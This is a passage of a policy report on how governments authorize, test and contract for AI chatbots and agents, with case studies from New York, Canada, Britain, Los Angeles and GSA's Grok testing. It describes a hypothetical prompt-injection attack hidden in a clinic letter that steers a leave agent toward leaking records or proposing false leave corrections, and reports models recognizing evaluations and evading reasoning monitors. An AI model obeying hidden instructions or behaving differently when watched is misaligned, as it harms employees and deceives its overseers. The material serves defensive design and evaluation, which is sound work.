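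The decision still had a reasonable defense. "People needed insurance," one HHS official told HHS OIG, and a delay could have left some without it. A smaller launch might have been better than either a full launch or a delay. Another official called it "a crazy idea" to launch to 300 million Americans on day one. If CMS had opened the site to one or two states first, untested controls would have exposed fewer people.

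Some evidence about an AI system will always be missing, because nobody can finish testing a chatbot's answers the way CMS could have finished testing its passwords and firewalls. For a chatbot, an agency can meet a condition such as "complete testing within 90 days" with any test at all, unless the official also states how many questions to ask, which attacks to try and what error rate is acceptable.

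### What NIST has drafted for AI

NIST's control overlays should eventually set out what AI-specific evidence agencies should put in the package, but NIST has so far outlined only the one for predictive AI, which might forecast when a machine will break down or score job applicants. NIST (2026) planned to publish a full draft by the end of June, but its project page still listed none in October. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

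The outline assumes that an organization already uses the moderate baseline, and it works through 11 controls as examples.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the outline adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Limits on AI agents and services as well as people, with separate identities for each service |
| Baseline configuration | Yes | Records of the model, its software libraries and its data pipeline |
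| Impact analysis | Yes | A check on how a change affects the model's behavior |
| Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model |
| Real-time monitoring | Yes | Alerts for attempts to corrupt the model, evade it or extract information from it |
| Threat modeling | No | Tracking of weaknesses in models, data sets and tools |
| Quality metrics | No | Thresholds that a model should meet before deployment |
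| Reuse of threat information | No | Lessons from earlier AI deployments |
| Denial-of-service detection | No | Monitoring for uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
| Prevention of exfiltration | No | Tests of whether outsiders can extract training data |
| Detection of unauthorized commands | No | Screening of input for system-level commands |

An agency that adopted all 11 controls would add six to its baseline and get advice on how to apply the other five, which it already has. The outline does not reword any requirement, and NIST lets organizations adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. The outline also lists nearly 50 other controls that NIST may include, such as penetration testing, output filtering and fail-safe procedures.

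The entry on quality metrics comes closest to requiring evidence about a model's behavior, but each organization would set its own thresholds. In the entry on unauthorized commands, NIST compares screening for them to the way organizations identify SQL injection. That approach may work for a model that reads numbers from sensors, or for catching an actual database command, but not for an instruction hidden in a résumé that a language model reads.

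NIST is also writing a cybersecurity profile for AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and countering attackers who use AI. It adds considerations about AI to the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations of all kinds (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). The profile could help an agency set priorities, but it does not add controls to SP 800-53. After three working sessions in April and May 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page listed the project's status as "reviewing comments".

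### The Pentagon's faster route

In September 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework that civilian agencies use. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, officials had spent months vowing to "blow up" the old framework. The new one has five phases, starting with design, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

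In the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memorandum dated January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be available within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He called for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the authorization process comes from policy rather than statute, so the board could probably waive a good deal of it.

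Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, has argued that the department historically deployed too little AI. Moving faster could also improve security, because newer models have tended to resist prompt injection better, and an authorization that keeps an old model in place for three years also keeps its weaknesses. Reciprocity also avoids duplicate work, as FedRAMP was meant to do.

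The main argument against the 30-day rule is that it creates a deadline like HealthCare.gov's every time a vendor releases a model. Thirty days is enough to test one well-defined use, if the testers have prepared. But Hegseth also wants to give leading models to three million civilian and military personnel, and nobody could test every use in a month.

The incentives also favor deployment. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI, along with measures of its use and its effect on the mission. The memorandum has no comparable measure for errors or security failures. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he said the department now treats barriers such as authorization and testing as "operational risks". A security chief in that department might well hesitate to send a warning like the one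 CMS received a week before launch.

The department could reduce this conflict by replacing models quickly while keeping strict limits on what they can access. Hegseth's memorandum partly allows for this, because it requires systems in which other companies can replace individual components.

### Authorizing what an AI system can reach and do

An agency can specify which records an AI agent's account can open, but nobody can specify everything the language model will say. To test a requirement that the agent never reveal another employee's medical leave, someone would have to try every way of asking. If the requirement is instead that the agent's account cannot open other employees' records, a tester can log in with that account, request a record and see whether the database refuses. The refusal does not depend on how an attacker words an email, and it should still work after the vendor replaces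 the model.

The authorization can therefore focus on what the agent can read, what it can change, and where it can send information. To steal records through prompt injection, an attacker generally needs an agent that can read them, a way to get text into the agent's input, and a route for sending the records out. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft. HealthCare.gov's supporting systems left a route out because they could reach the public internet, which GAO warned could let an attacker send data to an outside system.

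These limits have to be in the conventional software around the model, not in the agent's instructions, which an attacker's text may override. The agent also needs its own account, because an agent using an administrator's account can do everything the administrator can.

### An agent that handles leave requests

Suppose the human resources office replaces its leave chatbot with an agent. An employee emails a question or a request and may attach a document, such as a letter from a clinic. The agent reads the email, looks up the employee's leave record, drafts a reply and, if necessary, proposes a correction to the balance. The authorizing official agrees to sign on these terms:

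| Limit | How the agency enforces it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The database rejects any change from the agent's account | The agent alters balances directly |
| Separated data | Each request opens only the sender's own record | One employee's email exposes another's record |
| Human approval | A specialist approves each correction, and the leave program then makes it | The agent acts on a proposal that nobody has seen |
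| Restricted replies | The mail server delivers replies only to the sender and removes web links | The agent sends records to an outside address |

An attacker hides instructions in a clinic's letter, telling the agent to collect everyone's medical leave records and email them to an outside address. The model obeys, but the database opens only the sender's record and the mail server blocks the outside address, so the attacker obtains nothing. The system also removes links, because a link's address can carry information and an employee who clicked on one could unknowingly send her own record to the attacker.

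The attacker might do better with a smaller request, such as hidden text telling the agent to propose restoring eight days of leave and to describe the letter as proof of illness. This proposal breaks none of the access rules. If the new balance is under 30 days, the leave program will accept it too, and only the specialist can stop it. If she reads only the agent's summary, she will probably approve it. The approval screen should therefore show her the original letter, including any hidden text, and the leave program should supply the old and new balances so that the agent cannot misstate them.

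Even a careful specialist will miss some mistakes. If the agent proposes 200 corrections each working day, she sees about 50,000 a year, and if one in 500 is wrong, 100 of those are mistakes. She lets 10 through if she catches 90% of them, and 50 if she starts to click "approve" out of habit and catches only half. At one minute each, the approvals take more than three hours a day, so her manager may soon suggest approving small corrections automatically. That change would remove the only check on the eight-day attack, and it needs a new decision from the authorizing official.

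The limits can also fail. Someone may give the agent extra access for a special project and forget to remove it. At HealthCare.gov, the contractor in charge of database accounts told GAO that it could not manage them properly, partly because other users did not say which accounts they still needed. An agency with dozens of agents could easily have the same problem, so somebody should regularly compare each agent's actual permissions with the ones in its authorization.

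Strict limits also make the agent less useful. If it could change balances itself, it would save the specialist three hours a day, and if it could read every record, it could tell a manager who will be away in August. The official has to decide whether such benefits are worth the added risk, but can at least see what each new permission would expose.

Access limits do not prevent wrong answers. If the agent emails an employee the wrong carry-over limit, no software blocks the message, and she may lose days of leave she could have used. Even with no access to agency records and no power to change anything, the benefits chatbot could convince an eligible mother not to apply. An official who looked only at its permissions would consider it one of the agency's safest systems.

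## Testing an AI system before staff or the public use it

Access limits can keep a chatbot from retrieving records it shouldn't, but an agency can find out how often it gives wrong answers only by asking it questions and checking the answers. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact uses before launch and largely leaves the method to them.

### Designing the test

Suppose the benefits agency is about to test its eligibility chatbot. The best source of test questions is the agency's phone line and inbox, which hold thousands of real questions, with bad spelling, missing facts and sometimes two problems in one message. Questions that the project team makes up tend to be easier, because the team knows the rules and the agency's words for them. The team draws a random sample of real questions from a recent month, removes names and claim numbers, and then adds extra questions on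 subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, such as disability payments and appeal deadlines. It reports the results for the extra questions separately, since including them would distort the overall error rate.

Two benefits specialists then separately write the correct answer to each question. They don't see the chatbot's answers first, because a fluent wrong answer can persuade even an expert. If the specialists disagree, the agency has probably found a rule that its own staff apply inconsistently, and it needs to settle the rule before it can mark the chatbot wrong. Scorers compare the chatbot's answers with the agreed ones and mark each as correct, incomplete, wrong or refused. A refusal to answer a proper question has to count as a failure, or the vendor could get a perfect score by making the chatbot decline anything difficult.

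The developers are allowed to see only half of the questions. They will adjust the chatbot until it handles those well, so the agency judges it by its score on the other half. The testers ask each question perhaps five times, in separate conversations, because models often answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. A question passes only if all five answers are right, and the five attempts count as one question when the agency works out its sample size.

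Testing how the chatbot handles hostile users takes a separate exercise, which security staff call red teaming. Skilled testers try to make the chatbot do things it shouldn't, and change their approach after each failed attempt. They might try to extract another applicant's details or get it to enter a false income on a form. They then report which attacks worked and how much effort each one took, details that would be lost if the results were averaged with the accuracy score.

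The authorizing official should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The 3/n rule covers only tests with no failures, and a chatbot will usually fail some questions, so the plan has to state how many wrong answers the agency will accept. If the official wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, the result in any row of this table would be sufficient.

| Questions in the test | Wrong answers allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a true error rate of 2% passes |
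|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% |

A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing any one of these tests. The shortest test therefore protects the public as well as the longest, but it would reject a good product 70% of the time. A project team that believes in its product and has a launch date will then want to try again with new questions. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing the 59-question test at least once in five attempts. Paying for the longer test at the start removes much of the temptation to retest.

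Whether 5% is good enough depends on the service people get now, which the agency can measure by having callers ask its phone staff the same questions.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) built it on Microsoft's cloud platform as part of MyCity, a website that was supposed to bring all city services together.

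In March 2024, reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked New York City's AI chatbot questions that a business owner might ask. Some of the answers would have led businesses to break the law, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It indicated that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

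These are routine questions, and city employees could have written the correct answers in an afternoon. Even if the chatbot got only one in ten such questions wrong, a 30-question test would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised the city would fix it. OTI added a disclaimer telling users not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice, and users eventually had to accept its limitations before asking anything. OTI also improved some answers, but The Markup found that the office seemed to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

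A disclaimer leaves the checking to users, who asked because they did not know the rule. British research suggests that many will not check. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that some users of a UK government chatbot thought its answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from the government's website. Others were confident that they would spot any mistake. The designers responded by telling users, before their first question, that such systems can present false information confidently.

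### What the city's auditors found

The city's elected comptroller, who audits its agencies, examined the whole MyCity project, on which OTI had spent more than $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on December 30, has a few pages on the chatbot. The auditors asked it ordinary questions about city procedures, repeated questions that press reports said it had answered wrongly, and tested it with inappropriate content and in languages other than English.

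The auditors also asked identical questions more than once. When they first asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. The second time, it gave a detailed answer. It failed to give a useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but gave one for a "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors said this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

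OTI replied that generative AI does not always give consistent answers, which is true, and that the auditors were relying on isolated examples. The second objection has some force, because the audit does not give the number of questions or an overall score, and the auditors acknowledged that their results could not be generalized to all of the chatbot's answers. They showed that the chatbot gave inconsistent answers more than a year after the first press reports, but not how often it did so.

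OTI claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate week after week. The auditors found that OTI had calculated this from the number of prompts "recorded", which was smaller than the number of questions users had asked. Using all the questions, the auditors calculated accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. OTI had also left out responses that it labeled as having "room for improvement". Its weekly report recorded no inconsistent responses in August, although the auditors had found some easily.

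The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Fifty of the 70 were negative, so the auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction. OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, or roughly 50 out of 2,200. Neither number is a good estimate of how often the answers failed users. People who click are often annoyed, while someone who acts on a wrong answer without realizing it has no reason to click. Neither side had a few hundred randomly chosen answers scored by people who knew the rules, which would have settled the argument.

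Their dispute about speed shows why it is worth agreeing on a pass mark early. City policy requires simple pages to respond in under five seconds 90% of the time. By the same measure, the chatbot took between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds to answer questions about general city services, so the auditors failed it. OTI answered that these were complex transactions, for which the policy allows 50 seconds. Two years after launch, the two sides were still arguing over which part of the written policy applied.

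The auditors made seven recommendations, and OTI disagreed with all of them. The only one about testing the chatbot called for structured red teaming to find inaccurate or inconsistent answers. OTI wrote that it already did this and reviewed responses every week (New York City Comptroller, 2025). As evidence of red teaming, it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023, but the auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had looked for wrong answers.

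Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 facing a $12 billion budget gap. That month he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". The test had lasted more than two years, and OTI had told the auditors it had no plans to end the test. Labeling a public service a beta test makes little difference unless some results would lead the agency to withdraw the service.

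New York State's comptroller separately audited how OTI governs AI across the city in 2023. A follow-up found that OTI had not finished creating procedures for monitoring the accuracy of the city's AI tools, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### Six questions for Canada's tax chatbot

Canadian auditors tested the tax agency's human agents as well as its chatbot. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* describes 167 calls that auditors placed to the agency between February and May 2025. Agents accurately answered 17% of general questions about individual taxes, 54% of questions about business taxes and 56% of questions about benefits.

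The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which got two right. Other publicly available AI tools got five right, according to a parliamentary committee transcript on openparliament.ca. Auditor General Karen Hogan explained that the agency had given Charlie only general information about personal income tax, while some of the questions were about business taxes. Charlie was also an older kind of chatbot that followed rules instead of generating text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025).

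Six questions can reveal a gap like the missing business tax information, but they are too few to give a reliable accuracy percentage. Charlie answered two of the six correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The range for the public tools is about 36% to nearly 100%, which overlaps heavily with Charlie's.

Hogan nevertheless told reporters that Charlie "got it right 33 per cent of the time" and was a little more accurate than an agent on personal taxes, CJME reported. The 33% included business questions, and on those the agents did much better than 17%. Comparing Charlie with people was still a good idea, and it would have worked if the auditors had asked Charlie every question they asked the agents.

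The Canada Revenue Agency replaced its chatbot, Charlie, with a generative version in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reported that the old version had once met a 70% accuracy threshold in internal tests, and that the new one scored about 90% before release. The agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) briefing states that the agency was also expanding the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. The 90% score would be much more informative if the agency published how many questions it asked and whether they covered the new pages.

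The agency could get a good estimate of the chatbot's accuracy in real use by scoring a random sample of its answers. It acknowledged that it could not confirm the accuracy without reviewing every interaction, but only an exact figure requires that. If the true figure is around 90%, a sample of 400 answers would give a result within about three percentage points of it. The sample does not need to grow with the number of questions, so 400 would be enough for the roughly 18 million that Charlie had received since its launch.

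### How Britain tested GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, has published a much fuller account of its trials of GOV.UK Chat. The system searches official guidance and uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to write an answer from what it finds. GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. It added users in stages, starting with a dozen people and then inviting 1,000, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024).

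Nearly 70% of the people in the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat found its answers useful. The Government Digital Service did not launch it because the answers "did not reach the highest level of accuracy" that a site like GOV.UK demands, according to its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). That was a good decision, because user satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy. People who don't know the rules can find a wrong answer useful and not discover the error until they act on it.

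*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes two larger pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. GDS also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and reviewers checked the answers to 1,338 questions that the chatbot was meant to handle.

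GDS reported that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers together, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many answers failed because they covered only part of the question. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 checked answers, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way. GDS measured refusals separately and found that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. OTI's accuracy figure would have been easier to interpret alongside a similar answer rate.

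The survey results are much weaker evidence. GDS reported that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses that GDS analyzed in the app pilot. If they come from those responses, the true share of users who found the chatbot useful could easily be as low as 60% or as high as 86%, even before accounting for the fact that most of the 641 users are missing from the survey.

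The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria on which the development team scored each version of the chatbot. Three of them check whether an answer sticks to GOV.UK content, gets its facts right and includes everything necessary. The others are relevance, consistency and the risk of embarrassing the government. Every new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. The team also ruled out fixes aimed at individual questions, because a chatbot that covers hundreds of thousands of pages will mostly be asked questions that nobody has tested.

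During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported that the chatbot's safeguards stopped all of them. This is encouraging, but most of those users were probably just curious. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, attacked the system more seriously before release. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes those checks as thorough but gives neither the number of attacks nor the number that got through.

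GDS switched the chatbot on for all app users on March 26, 2026, without announcing it, so that the team could watch how people used it. By the official launch on May 14, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS said that performance matched the pilot. At 90% accuracy, up to 1,500 of those answers fell short in some way. GDS was entitled to decide whether that was acceptable, and it had far better evidence for its decision than New York had. However, GDS never named a score that would have stopped the release in its posts about the pilots and the launch, so a reader cannot tell whether it would have decided differently at 85%.

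### Los Angeles and its supplier

The main problem in Los Angeles was the vendor's finances, which even a careful trial of this kind would not have exposed. In March 2024, the city's school district introduced "Ed", a chatbot to guide students and parents through grades, attendance and school services. A startup called AllHere had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. About three months later, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave because it was running out of money, and the district switched the chatbot off after paying the company roughly $3 million. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the system had sent students' personal information to outside companies that did not need it. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors.

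The district needed to look at AllHere's accounts, trace where student data went, and find out who could keep the service running if the company failed. Nobody could have learned any of this by asking the chatbot questions.

### Central testing

Few agencies have staff who can attack a language model skillfully, and it would be wasteful for every agency to attack the same model separately. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) does some of this work for other agencies through USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. GSA launched it in 2025 as an "evaluation suite" that agencies can use for free.

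GSA tests models before it adds them. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had set up a safety team and a red-teaming method, with measures of performance and harm. The tests cover how well a model resists attack and whether it can spread hate speech. A safety board then considers the results.

GSA approves "families" of models instead of individual ones. This saves time when a company releases a new version every few weeks, but an agency that relies on a family's approval should check that GSA tested the version and settings it plans to use.

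In March 2026, GSA announced a partnership with CAISI, the NIST center that helped analyze the large prompt injection competition. CAISI agreed to supply testing tools, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and advise on trying models in real federal work. The two also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This could fill part of the gap that FedRAMP leaves on prompt injection.

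A central laboratory can only test what agencies have in common. It can find out whether a model tends to obey hidden instructions, but not whether a benefits chatbot counts a child's disability payment as income. Checking that requires testing the finished product with the agency's own rules, documents and filters in place. The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to this by running test attacks on GOV.UK Chat itself, and its testers also advised on the filters that block bad questions and answers.

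### What testers found about Grok

The purchase of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much such tests matter in practice. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social network X. xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code. FedScoop, citing Wired, reported that GSA had been preparing a deal with xAI but dropped it because of these messages.

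GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the problem and looked for systematic bias. The results went to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). In September 2025, GSA announced an agreement that let agencies buy Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. GSA did not add Grok to USAi at that point, although it offered Grok's main competitors there.

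The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 2026) described a much less favorable report by a GSA team. The team found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases, meaning that Grok was too willing to do what it was told when it ran without extra filters. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Grok was still missing from USAi, largely for safety reasons, although GSA officials had received orders to put xAI's logo on the site.

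The two GSA findings may be compatible, since a model that is unsafe without filters can be usable with them, and the 2025 approval came with guidelines. GSA has not released enough about either test for outsiders to tell whether they are. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had followed its established procedures. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

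The Journal found similar doubts in the Defense Department. In November 2024, a classified National Security Agency review of several language models concluded that Grok raised security concerns that others, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. The review deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. During the Biden administration, the department's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because xAI had done too little red teaming. Officials did find Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. These accounts come from unnamed people describing documents that the public cannot read, so they deserve some caution.

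The warnings did not stop the purchases. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside contracts for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It agreed to allow Grok in classified settings in the same week as the Journal's report, according to GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*. By then the department was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. xAI had agreed to such use, and its agreement may well have mattered more than any test result.

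Testing seems to have affected where employees could use Grok more than whether the government bought it. A Reuters investigation found Grok in only three of more than 400 federal AI uses from 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Doubts about safety may have contributed to the low number, but so may Grok's late start and strong competition.

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot that GSA runs on Grok and Google's Gemini. It answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. On the first day, the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 election, and it replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. Within hours it had begun refusing "political questions" (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The next day, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported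 that some users were still getting answers while others got refusals.

Because of the new refusals, the chatbot was by that evening slightly different from the product in any test GSA had run before the launch. Outsiders then ran their own tests. One doctor, for example, asked the chatbot 37 health questions and published what it got right and wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

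### Models that recognize a test

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being evaluated, which has become harder to defend. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs than before that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could detect when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes this finding from the model's system card, OpenAI's account of its own safety tests. According to the same card, the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which are one of the main ways for a tester to notice that a model has recognized a test.

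Test scenarios are often easy to recognize. They tend to be tidy, with invented names, a single temptation and no history, and models are trained on a great deal of published writing about how researchers test AI. A model that detects such clues might follow its rules more carefully than it would in actual use. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training could have taught the model to behave better in situations that look like tests.

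A model's ability to detect a test probably matters little to the accuracy of a leave or benefits chatbot. A model that lacks the agency's limit on carrying over leave cannot produce it just because it detects signs of a test. This ability matters more for conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its assigned task, reports its failures or refuses harmful requests. Central laboratories try to measure such conduct, so their results may be more reassuring than they should be.

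Agencies can make their tests harder for the model to recognize. The questions drawn from the phone line and inbox help because they look like the messages the chatbot will receive after launch. The agency can also have the chatbot draft a reply to every incoming email for a month, while employees answer the emails as usual without seeing the drafts. Specialists later compare the drafts with the employees' replies for a random sample of emails. The model could not easily distinguish this test from ordinary work by the emails or the setting.

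A silent trial works less well for an agent that changes records, because the agency cannot let the agent make real changes as a test. The agency has to build a copy of the system with invented employees, and a capable model may recognize that it is a copy. A good result on the copy is weaker evidence, so the official should still rely mainly on limits to the agent's access.

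## Contract terms

Some of these tests need the vendor's cooperation. An agency can insist on knowing which version of a model it is using, or on running its own questions through the live product, only if the contract gives it the right. A contract can also specify what the vendor may do with the agency's records, when the agency may test the product or switch it off, and each side's obligations when the contract ends, though it cannot list the correct answer to every question that employees might ask a chatbot.

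### What OMB requires of AI contracts

OMB's main rules on buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, issued on April 3, 2025, alongside its memorandum on high-impact AI. They cover contracts from solicitations issued from about October 2025 onward. Agencies must forbid vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent. They must also guard against dependence on one vendor, for example with terms on moving data to a competitor, and favor AI produced in the United States. For high-impact uses, the contract must let the agency carry out the required safeguards, because an agency can hardly assess a model without information from its vendor.

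M-26-04, from December 2025, deals with political bias. It implements a July 2025 executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order also makes a vendor pay decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract over a violation of these terms that the vendor did not fix in time. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, says OMB's guidance adds transparency, documentation and disclosure duties for contractors.

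Both memoranda leave the contract wording to agencies. GSA wrote a standard clause, 552.239-7001, and published two drafts before adopting the text now in force.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft in March 2026 and the second in June. It issued the current version at the end of September, and contracting officers have had to use it in new GSA solicitations since October 19. The table compares the main terms.

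| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data, unless incidental or part of a common product | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Origin rules remain, with exceptions for some open models |
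| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractors must "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
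| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its codified regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), such deviations apply to new solicitations. Contracting officers can choose whether to add them to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the other side something of value. An agency that bought its chatbot in 2025 may therefore have none of these terms in its contract.

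GSA announced in the spring that it would consider comments on the March draft but would not issue a formal response (GSA, 2026). Readers mostly have to infer its reasons for each change from companies' objections and the edits that followed.

The March draft was the broadest. It applied even to AI that a contractor used while doing the work, and it would have required contractors to disclose all such systems within 30 days of winning the contract. Companies objected that this covered almost any firm whose staff used an AI assistant. The June draft therefore excluded language models that were incidental to the contract or embedded in "a common commercial product", such as a word processor.

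ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), submitted for small technology companies, pointed out that ChatGPT might be popular enough to qualify for that exception as a common commercial product. The clause would then have exempted ChatGPT but covered a small company's specialized medical model. GSA dropped the exception, and Will reported that the version in force expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. That includes a word processor with a new "summarize" button, if the contract contains the clause and employees use the button on government data.

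A drawback of the narrower scope is that the current clause generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Under the March draft, a consultant who used a private chatbot subscription to draft a study for the agency would have had to disclose it. Now the consultant has to disclose it only if the contracting officer adds a requirement. GSA could have kept a one-sentence duty to disclose, which would have burdened contractors much less than the full set of terms in the March draft.

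### Who owns the data and who may read it

Every version has kept the government's ownership of its data. The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined government data as everything employees submit to the AI system and everything it produces for them. The contractor could not train a model on this data, use it for marketing, or keep it after the contract ended. The contractor also had to keep the data logically separate from other customers' data and follow "eyes off" procedures, which limit when the contractor's staff may read it.

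The June draft added a ban on selling government data and listed automated controls to keep people from reading it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that these controls included logs that record processing without capturing the data itself. Such logs protect privacy, but they would do little to explain why the chatbot told someone she could carry 35 days of leave into the next year, so the agency needs to keep its own copy of the conversations.

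Companies were more worried about ownership of the answers. Under the June draft, for example, the government would own every answer it got from a consulting firm's chatbot, even those drawn from the firm's private salary database. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to agencies, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this could transfer a contractor's property to the government without payment. GSA largely accepted the point. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the current definition of outputs excludes the underlying data of the contractor and third parties.

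GSA also extended protection to what it calls "government usage context", records that reveal how the government works. If lawyers at an agency suddenly ask a chatbot 400 questions about one company, the vendor's usage records could reveal an investigation even without the text of the questions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at a public session in July.

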